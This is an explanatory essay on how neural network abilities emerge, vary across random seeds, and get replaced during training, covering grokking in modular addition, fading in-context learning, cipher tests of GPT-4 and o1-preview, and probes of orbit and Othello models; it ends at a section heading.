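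Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text and MMLU questions in varying proportions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or more, and above 20%, all of them scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level consistently with only 10% MMLU.

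A score near zero on a four-option test is far worse than guessing, so the model was not producing valid answers at all. The split was therefore mainly between models that had relearned the format and models that had not. The experiment is also weak evidence about whether knowledge of law or chemistry would vary between fresh runs, because most of each network kept its original training. The most useful result is that the training loss formed a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds, while the loss on MMLU was clustered. Nobody could have told from a model's training loss which cluster it belonged to.

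A grammar experiment shows the same thing in networks trained from scratch. The networks learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?". Every question in the training data fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. Only the second is right for English. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is part of the unicorn's description, and the researchers kept such questions for the test. When the networks had six layers and the training set was designed to favour the correct rule, most of the 80 runs scored 100% on the test, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

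### Attention patterns in the Pythia models

Zhao and colleagues show that runs diverge but not what differs inside the networks. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the difference in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on a mixture of the tokens' information in those proportions. The weights form a grid called the attention pattern. A pattern is sparse if nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens.

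Researchers studied Pythia, a family of openly released language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed. In one test, the prompt counted from 1 to 9 and then again from 1 to 8, and a model passed if it gave 9 the highest probability as the next token. All ten runs passed at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned to pass at very different points in training, though larger models did so earlier on average. The researchers found similar variation with three other prompts, which involved completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

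In each case, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or roughly two billion tokens, apart, so even a rise that looks abrupt could have been spread over that much training. A plot of probability can also hide earlier progress. If the probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the line still looks flat, but the loss on that token has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9.

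The evidence that attention matters is stronger, because the researchers intervened on it. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that passed, recorded the attention patterns, and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, one head at a time. They picked the 16 heads whose patterns most raised the probability of the right token. Inserting only those 16 patterns together into the earlier checkpoint closed most of the gap between the two. On the counting prompt, one of the heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token that needed copying. Before the gain, both had spread their attention almost evenly.

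Once the earlier model had the right information in the right place, it could evidently do most of the remaining computation. However, the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to demonstrate the result. When they tried several copying prompts on the largest models, the sets of important heads overlapped by only 23% on average, though this was about five times the overlap expected from random sets. The important heads are partly shared across copying prompts and partly specific to each one.

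Two artificial tasks allowed a cleaner test because the correct attention pattern was known in advance. In one, the network received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each depending on whether the sum of certain input bits was odd or even. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time it learned the pattern for another output bit, and different seeds learned the bits in different orders. When each output depended on eight inputs, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores in the right places, the network learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

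This may explain why luck matters. Until a head starts attending to the right tokens, small changes to its attention pattern barely reduce the loss, so gradient descent gets little signal to follow. Networks with more heads did better on the artificial tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches separately, which would give larger models more chances to find the right pattern. They have not shown that this is why the larger Pythia models succeed more often.

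### Sudden changes that come on schedule

An abrupt change need not depend on chance. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a network of 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of its correctly spelled words jumped from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of misspelled words peaked and then dropped sharply, while the loss fell smoothly throughout. They interpret this as a reorganisation similar to a phase transition in physics, such as water turning to vapour.

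The case for a phase transition is weak, although the network did go from fragments to words quite quickly. Hong and Hong rely heavily on a "flip" in a statistical ratio. They cut the output into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. For correct words this ratio started near 1 and fell, while for incorrect words it started low and rose towards 1. But if each word were correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio would be 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. Any improvement in spelling, sudden or gradual, would then produce the flip.

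Hong and Hong acknowledge that they studied one architecture and one small body of text, did not connect their statistics to anything inside the network, and did not do the scaling analysis physicists use to identify a true phase transition. Their five runs also changed at about the same time, so the runs provide little evidence that sudden gains occur at random.

Some better-documented changes happen at predictable times too. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model to predict whatever followed it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that these heads formed at nearly the same point in training across three seeds, and that a formula based on batch size and context length predicted that point well. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that the point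 at which networks learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps across three seeds, but that they always learned easy tasks before hard ones. The seed seems to matter more for some abilities than for others.

### Evidence from larger models

On ordinary benchmarks, the seed usually makes little difference. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained most of the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues later studied. Only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size, and both had spikes in training loss. But models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement is probably guesswork on questions that neither model could answer, but it shows that average accuracy can hide large differences between runs.

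Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing this on a larger scale in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the initial values. On most of the 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation between runs was less than one percentage point. This suggests that abilities all the models had already acquired vary little between runs. It is much weaker evidence about abilities on the verge of appearing, because the models still scored near chance on MMLU (25.9%) and solved only 4% of the GSM8K problems. When the team trained a model with 13 billion parameters for longer, its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens. That was a single run, so we don't know whether the jump would have come at a different point with another seed.

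More recent results are mixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters each differed by only 0.5 points on average across tasks, but by 1.6 points on a grammar test. Fine-tuning can be far less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed only in their seed, yet the model never gave an answer in the requested form on 3% to 41% of questions, depending on the run.

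Small models are a poor guide to how often a large one will lack a given ability, because success becomes more likely with size in most of these experiments. Any current commercial model has the abilities that some small Pythia models learn and others don't. Large models could still differ in the same way at the edge of what they can do, where success is uncertain. But Baherwani and colleagues studied only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they leave open whether their findings extend further.

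### What average loss leaves undecided

Training selects for low average loss, and one ability may hardly affect that average. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss then falls by 0.0004, and other differences between two runs could easily hide a change that small. In the grammar experiment, the correct rule had no advantage on the training questions. Runs can therefore undergo the same selection and reach equally low loss, yet end with different abilities.

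An argument from selection therefore does not establish that a new model has an ability if it shows only that the training recipe favours the ability, or that an earlier model trained by the same recipe had it. The grammar networks also raise a difficulty for the normative reading. If a history of selection sets the standard of correctness, and that history fits both rules equally well, it is hard to see what makes the first-verb rule a mistake. English speakers would call it a mistake, but their standard comes from English, not from the network's training.

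Developers can add the missing selection by training several models from different seeds, testing each one for the ability and discarding the failures. This is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is, because the seeds vary without regard to the ability. If 30% of runs succeed, it takes a little over three attempts on average to get one that works. Repeating the training is practical for a small network but rarely for a very large one, so developers of large models usually have to test the only one they have.

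The test also has to include several prompts. All ten of the largest Pythia models completed the counting prompt, but only seven copied correctly on every prompt that Baherwani and colleagues tried.

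## Small networks in which one solution replaces another

A network can also hold two solutions to the same task at once during a single training run, and further training can replace one with the other. Researchers have followed this process in networks small enough to analyse in detail. In networks that learn a kind of addition, a general rule can replace memorised answers. Networks that learn to label pictures can develop the ability to use examples in the prompt, then later rely on memorised labels instead.

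### Addition modulo 113

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. This is addition modulo 12. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 = 37. The addition table modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Experimenters train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50.

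A network can reach 100% accuracy on the training entries either by memorising them one by one, which doesn't help with the missing entries, or by learning a rule that works for the whole table.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that networks can memorise their training data and learn the underlying rule only much later. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. In their best-known run, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the entries in the table. It was almost perfect on those entries in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the rest barely moved until step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000.

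Grokking was typical when the training set was only just large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, training and test accuracy rose together. On a task about reordering five objects, networks trained on 25–30% of the table took 40–50% longer to generalise for each percentage point of the table removed from training. On some tasks, the networks never learned a rule. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised their training examples, even with 95% of the table.

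### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training set. They then worked out how the finished network adds.

It treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds by turning. On a clock face each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network does the same with sines and cosines:

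1. It converts a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines them using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. It repeats this for several values of k and adds up the results.

This network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single value would separate the candidate answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to almost one full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five values count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

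Nanda and colleagues found strong evidence that the network works this way by intervening on it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Other networks may add differently, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers got different circuits for the same task by changing the training settings.

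Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they used two measures to look for it earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training entries when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on rotation for answers it had memorised.

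For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the rotation method was already forming. Test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers disappeared. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to "noise" from the memorised solution, which swamps the general one until this clean-up. All-or-nothing scoring explained much of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic, but it cannot explain this sudden drop because test loss is a continuous metric.

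These measures are seriously limited because they depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found by analysing the finished network. The researchers also say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

### Weight decay and the cost of memorising

It is not obvious why training would replace memorised answers that are already 100% correct on the training set. One explanation is weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that developers often add to the loss. If U is the ordinary loss and x stands for the parameters, training with this penalty reduces

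U + (λ/2) Σ xᵢ²,

where λ sets its strength. Gradient descent then follows dx/dt = −α(∇U + λx), so every parameter shrinks in proportion to its size unless the ordinary loss holds it up. Weight decay is therefore a second selection pressure, in favour of economy. It can remove by-products that the ordinary loss would leave alone.

Nanda and colleagues found that the sum of squared parameters fell smoothly while the rotation method formed, then fell sharply during the clean-up. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. Power and colleagues had already found that weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes they tried.

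*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a theory with testable predictions. A network gives each candidate answer a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Even when every training answer is right, a higher logit for the right answer lowers the loss further. Larger parameters produce higher logits but incur a larger penalty from weight decay. Varma and colleagues call a solution efficient if it produces high logits with small parameters.

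In an invented case, the rule yields a logit of 2 per unit of parameter size and memorising yields 1. Reaching a logit of 10 then takes 5 units with the rule and 10 with memorising. The penalty is proportional to the square of parameter size, so it is four times as large for memorising. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorised answers, even though both are perfect on the training data. The change comes late because the rule takes longer to learn.

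Varma and colleagues reproduced the delayed jump in a simulation that used two ready-made lookup tables in place of learned solutions. The jump did not occur when they made the general table less efficient, and it occurred without delay when the two tables were equally quick to learn.

Memorising should require larger parameters with every extra training example, while the rule should require the same size however many examples there are. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, did need larger parameters as the training set grew, but networks that used the rotation method did not. Below some critical training set size, memorising should therefore require smaller parameters than the rule, and weight decay should favour it.

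Varma and colleagues tested this by continuing to train networks that had learned the whole addition table on only part of it. With small enough subsets, accuracy on the other entries fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this ungrokking. As they had predicted, the change was sharp and came at almost the same subset size regardless of weight decay strength.

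This result is a problem for the view that selection filters out errors. The researchers only removed examples, and every remaining example still fitted the rule. With the small training set, selection eliminated a correct rule, although the same pressure can favour one when the training set is large.

The critical size depends on the network's starting point. Networks that had already learned the whole table kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while one that started from random parameters needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues concede that a single threshold is too simple, because the starting point affects which solutions training finds.

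Chance also affects which version of the rule a network learns. Varma and colleagues note that the frequencies a network ends up using are typically those that were strongest in its random starting parameters. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise attributes these frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which lucky initial values give some parts of a network a head start.

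### Grokking without weight decay

Grokking does not always need weight decay. Power and colleagues' million-step run used none. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation and suspect that gradient descent has some built-in tendency with a similar effect.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a more mundane obstacle that weight decay helps to avoid. To turn logits into probabilities, a network exponentiates each one and divides by the total. Once all its training answers are right, it can lower the loss by multiplying every logit by the same factor, without changing its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that from then on, the gradient mostly scales up the logits in this way. Eventually the correct logit is so much larger than the others that rounding removes their terms from the total. The loss becomes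 exactly zero, the correct answers stop contributing to the gradient, and learning stalls.

They tested this explanation in several ways:

- **Avoiding the rounding error.** They replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Networks trained on 40% of the addition table, which had been stuck at chance without weight decay, now grokked. The overall size of their parameters rose substantially as they did so.
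- **Blocking the useless direction.** They removed from each update the part that merely scaled the existing parameters up or down. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no long period of memorising first.
- **Making memorisation harder.** They gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead of a symbol of its own. Training and test accuracy then rose together without any penalty.

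So grokking requires neither weight decay nor shrinking parameters. Prieto and colleagues think weight decay mainly stops the pointless scaling and the rounding errors that follow. On this view, the ordinary loss already favours the rule, and weight decay mostly keeps training going long enough for the rule to replace memorisation.

But the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof that, in a broad class of networks, gradient descent keeps increasing the correct logit's lead over the others, relative to the size of the parameters, even after training accuracy reaches 100%. That ratio is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. Training could then select for efficient solutions without an explicit penalty, even while the parameters grow. Rounding errors also don't obviously explain ungrokking, in which a network that has found the rule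 goes back to memorising. Weight decay is probably one of several factors that favour the rule, and whether the network learns it depends partly on the size of the training set.

### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning can also emerge and then fade during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label a picture of a handwritten character after seeing eight labelled pictures. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept the same label throughout training.

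The network could look for a matching picture in the prompt and copy its label, or it could memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters. To test for copying, the researchers randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters in each prompt, which made memorised labels useless. To test for memory, they left out any picture that matched the last one.

Copying appeared first and then faded. Memory slowly improved, and the training loss kept falling throughout. Earlier researchers used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before copying reached its peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps. Making the networks deeper did not prevent copying from fading, but using more characters, or making some much more common than others, slowed the fading.

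They call this, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, because a narrower solution replaced a more general one. They then tried L2 regularisation, which, like weight decay, penalises large parameters. At moderate strengths, it kept copying from fading for as long as they trained, but the networks memorised little or nothing. When the penalty was too strong, copying faded again and memory did not develop.

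Varma and colleagues suggest that efficiency explains this too, because copying is a general method and more efficient than memorising thousands of labels. If so, pressure for efficiency favoured the more general solution in both cases. The two cases differed in the ordinary loss. Singh and colleagues suspected that copying can never quite eliminate this loss, because attention always gives a little weight to pictures that don't match. Memorised labels can remove the loss that remains.

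### Competition and cooperation between the two strategies

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller network, with two layers and only two labelled pictures in each prompt. The network had memorised which label belonged to each character, but it could use what it had memorised only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt, so pure memory had not replaced copying. The network chose the correct label 98.7% of the time when that label appeared beside the wrong picture, but did barely better than chance when the prompt contained neither the correct label nor a matching picture.

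The most revealing test swapped the two labels in the prompt. A network that copies from the prompt would give the new label, and one that relies on memory would give the old one. The networks gave the new label early in training and the old one later.

The two strategies shared most of the second layer, which finds a label in the prompt and copies it to the output, but differed in the first. Under the first strategy, heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, which let the second layer connect each label with its picture. Later they attended to the label itself. The researchers tested this by taking networks from different points in training and giving them all the second layer from the end of the run. Networks from after the initial flat stretch behaved almost exactly as they had with their own second layers, so changes in the first layer must have caused the switch.

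This sharing also helps to explain why copying appears at all if training eventually discards it. The memory-based strategy that later replaces copying first helps it to develop. When the researchers used data on which only copying worked, the network struggled to learn, but it learned to copy quickly once they gave it a second layer from a network that had finished the ordinary training. Second layers from networks trained only on the memory-based strategy also worked, if they came from the middle of training.

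Singh and colleagues capture this in a small mathematical model. Simplified, its loss is

(C + μ) × M + γK.

C is the error of the copying mechanism and M is the error of the memory-based one. K measures how much the parts that compete for the first layer are present together, and γ sets the penalty for that overlap. The small constant μ is the loss that copying cannot remove. If copying becomes perfect (C = 0), the first term is still μM, so reducing M still lowers the loss. Once M reaches zero, the first term is zero however large C is, so nothing maintains the copying mechanism and the overlap penalty removes it.

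The model also predicts that copying will last if μ is zero, because copying develops faster and the other strategy cannot then improve the fit. In a test of this prediction, the prompt contained the exact picture that the network had to label, rather than another drawing of the same character. Copying then persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network, although copying normally declines slowly there and the runs ended before that decline was complete. This is good evidence that a slight difference in how well the two strategies fit the data can determine which one lasts.

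### From toy tasks to language models

Modular addition is an unusually convenient case because anyone can check all 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues could also intervene on the network to confirm that it used a correct rule. Nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt. Nanda and colleagues also say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures apply only to this kind of task.

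The clean replacement of one solution by another may be unusual too. Varma and colleagues say their explanation of the sharp jump requires two distinct groups of solutions with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they form. *Omnigrok* (2022) found grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was generally weaker than in modular arithmetic and needed a slightly unusual set-up.

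Neither of the studies of fading in-context learning trained a large language model, though the circuits involved do exist in language models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes an analysis of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer abruptly improved at in-context learning as its induction heads formed. But ordinary text contains many different words, some much more common than others, and both properties slowed the fading in the small networks. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this might be why nobody had yet documented fading in large models. Their experiments show that in-context learning can fade while the loss improves, but not whether it will in a particular language model.

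### Selection between two correct answers

In both cases the competing solutions could answer every training question correctly, so training accuracy could not distinguish them. The outcome depended instead on parameter size or a small remaining difference in loss. Neither measures how well a solution works on new questions, though in modular addition the solution with smaller parameters was also the correct one once there was enough data.

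The addition networks give some support to the argument from selection, read as an empirical claim. Before the clean-up, memorised answers made the network wrong on most unseen entries, and continued training removed them. But ungrokking and the loss of copying show that selection also removes behaviour that works. Because labels never changed during training, the ability to follow a new label in the prompt did not improve the network's training performance. Its replacement was better by the training criterion but worse for a user who wants to introduce new labels.

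The swapped-label test poses the same problem for the normative reading as the grammar experiment did. Both answers are consistent with the training history, so only the user's purpose makes one of them a mistake.

A developer who finds a useful ability midway through training has to test for it again at the end, because the loss can keep falling even if the ability disappears.

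## Ciphers and planetary orbits as tests outside the training conditions

Most tests of a language model use questions much like those in its training text, so a high score can come from a general ability or from one that works only on familiar material. Changing the conditions can show which, as addition in base 9 did for arithmetic. Two groups of researchers have done this systematically, one with simple puzzles for language models and the other with a network that predicts planetary orbits.

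### Predicting failures from the training task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tried to predict where language models would fail before testing them. They took the method from the study of animals and people. For example, a bird called Clark's nutcracker hides thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, so we would expect it to have a better spatial memory than its relative the scrub jay, which relies much less on hidden seeds. Experiments confirm this.

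The corresponding problem for a language model is to predict the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues inferred that models would do better on tasks that are common in such text, and on questions whose answers are likely text, even when a fixed rule determines the answer and so likelihood should not matter. They cite Gould and Lewontin's paper as a reminder that explaining traits by their purpose can mislead. Stating the predictions in advance gives some protection against this, because the predictions can fail.

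Shift ciphers make a good test. They replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 2, "Meet me at noon" becomes "Oggv og cv pqqp". To decode the message, you move every letter back two places. Anyone who can do this for one shift can do it for all 25.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could not. The researchers gave it 100 encoded news sentences at each shift, told it the shift and showed it an example:

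| Shift | "Meet me at noon" in this cipher | Sentences GPT-4 decoded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nffu nf bu oppo | 82% |
| 2 | Oggv og cv pqqp | 2% |
| 3 | Phhw ph dw qrrq | 76% |
| 13 | Zrrg zr ng abba | 51% |

GPT-4 scored below 3% on all shifts except 1, 3 and 13, which are the three most common in a large sample of web text. Writers explaining ciphers naturally start with a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Frequency doesn't fully explain the scores, since 13 is by far the most common of the three shifts but GPT-4 scored lowest on it among them. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample.

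This gap remains under a finer measure than all-or-nothing scoring, which can exaggerate such gaps, as it did for GPT-3's arithmetic. GPT-4's answers averaged 3.4 single-character edits from the right sentence at a shift of 13, and 68.4 at a shift of 10. At a shift of 10, it sometimes produced a famous quotation unrelated to the message, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

GPT-4 also did better on the familiar version of other tasks. It formed a word from the first letters of a list 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. It sorted words correctly into alphabetical order in 80% of cases and into reverse order in 32%. Sorting numbers served as a control because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. The theory therefore predicts no gap, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%.

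### Likely and unlikely answers

To test the second prediction, the researchers kept the shift at 13 and varied how likely the sentences were. The likely sentences came from a news site. To make unlikely ones, they replaced some of the words with improbable words of the same length and shuffled the words, producing strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones, although the decoding procedure is the same for both.

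McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. For a coded message c and a candidate answer s,

P(s | c) ∝ P(c | s) × P(s),

where P(s) is the probability of the sentence as ordinary text and P(c | s) is the probability that encoding it would give this message. For a model that has mastered the cipher, P(c | s) is 1 for the right sentence and 0 for every other, so P(s) makes no difference. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly leaves some probability on wrong sentences, and P(s) then influences the choice.

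Suppose that a coded message decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and, to use invented numbers, that the coded letters favour "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, while ordinary English favours "own" by 1,000 to 1. The combined odds are 50 to 1 for "own", the wrong word. McCoy and colleagues argue only that we should expect a model to behave as if it made this calculation, not that it actually does. They altered one word in each of their news sentences in this way, and GPT-4 returned the more plausible original more often than the correct answer, including "own" for the sentence about the bridge.

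With a shift of 13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and encoded only 21% of them. This difference is hard to explain if the model was applying one general rule. It makes sense if the model relies on the output being likely, because encoded text looks like gibberish.

McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them. When they had the models decode step by step, accuracy rose considerably, but shifts of 1, 3 and 13 remained easier than neighbouring shifts.

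### Reasoning models

Their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The model was much better than earlier models at the rare versions of tasks. It scored 99.9% on second-letter acronyms and 100% on first-letter ones.

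o1-preview was still more accurate when the answer was likely. On shift ciphers, its accuracy fell from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. It also did better on common tasks than on rare ones again when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded likely sentences about equally well at shifts of 13 and 12, but did better at 13 when the sentences were less likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, even on tasks where it usually succeeded.

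McCoy and colleagues see both findings as support for their approach, because training for reasoning should help with such puzzles and the bias from pre-training should remain. That is plausible, but the theory could fit a fairly wide range of results, since it predicts an improvement and a remaining bias without specifying the size of either. OpenAI had also not published the details of o1's training.

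These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (July 2026) tests much newer models for a related weakness by having them copy text rather than decode ciphers. To make the text, researchers generated a random block of four to ten letters, each "a" or "b", repeated it to a length of 1,000, and then flipped each letter with a probability between 2% and 30%. With blocks of four and a 5% chance of a flip, about 81% of the blocks stay intact. A model that relies on the pattern would tend to "correct" the flipped letters, much as GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own".

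The test covered GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus. The paper's title states a conclusion about frontier models, but Gemini ran at a low reasoning setting and Qwen with reasoning switched off. The test is therefore weak evidence about what these models do when they reason at length, which was what helped o1-preview most.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that its orbit is an ellipse. Isaac Newton later found the law of gravity that explains the ellipses. It gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r², and it also answers questions that the ellipses do not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits makes the same advance.

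They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict a planet's next position. On new solar systems, the model's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Many researchers would look inside such a network for a "world model", an internal representation of whatever generates the data. Vafa and colleagues instead studied how the network learns something new. A small set of examples fits many different rules, so a learner has to fill the gaps with assumptions of its own, known as its inductive bias. A learner that represents the solar system as Newton did should fill them in terms of masses, positions and velocities. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe,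 works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate world model and list the quantities that make up its state. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, whose answers depend only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and record which inputs tend to receive similar answers.
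5. Compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

If the network relies on the state, orbits in similar states should get similar answers. But the fine-tuned copies often gave different answers for orbits in nearly the same state, and they also gave similar answers for orbits in very different states.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with about 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. They ran the program on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure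 recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions every time.

In 2024, Vafa and other collaborators reported a similar mismatch in transformers trained on taxi routes through New York. The models nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by their routes contained streets that do not exist.

### What the Othello network keeps track of

Othello gives a better idea of what a network learns in place of the expected world model. In a game like this, the state is the position on the board, and the probe reduces to two numbers. Let φ(x) be the board after a sequence of moves x, and let m(x) be the answer, 0 or 1, that a fine-tuned copy gives for it. Then

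R = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),
D = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

R is high if sequences that lead to the same board get the same answer, and D is high if different boards get different answers. Both are needed, because a network that always answers 1 has a perfect R and a D of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Their Othello transformer chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D. A transformer that started the small tasks from random parameters, with no Othello training, scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning the game had not taught the network to rely mainly on the board.

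The errors had a pattern, however, as the network was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned another type of network to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. Training on the next move would favour this result. A transformer can reread all the earlier moves at every turn, so it can work out which moves are legal without ever reconstructing the complete board.

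Other results from the same experiments are more favourable to the network. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to identify which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without Othello training. Earlier training also helped on two other questions about the board. The network had clearly learned a good deal that carries over to these tasks, though not a full model of the board. This fits the earlier finding that OthelloGPT's supposed board model is a large bag of heuristics.

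Krakauer and colleagues give the inverse square law as an example of an idea that carries over to other problems, since physicists apply it to gravity, electric charge and sound. They count applying abilities from one task to different tasks as one sign of emergence. The orbit network fails that test badly, while the Othello network partly passes it.

### Whether the tests are fair

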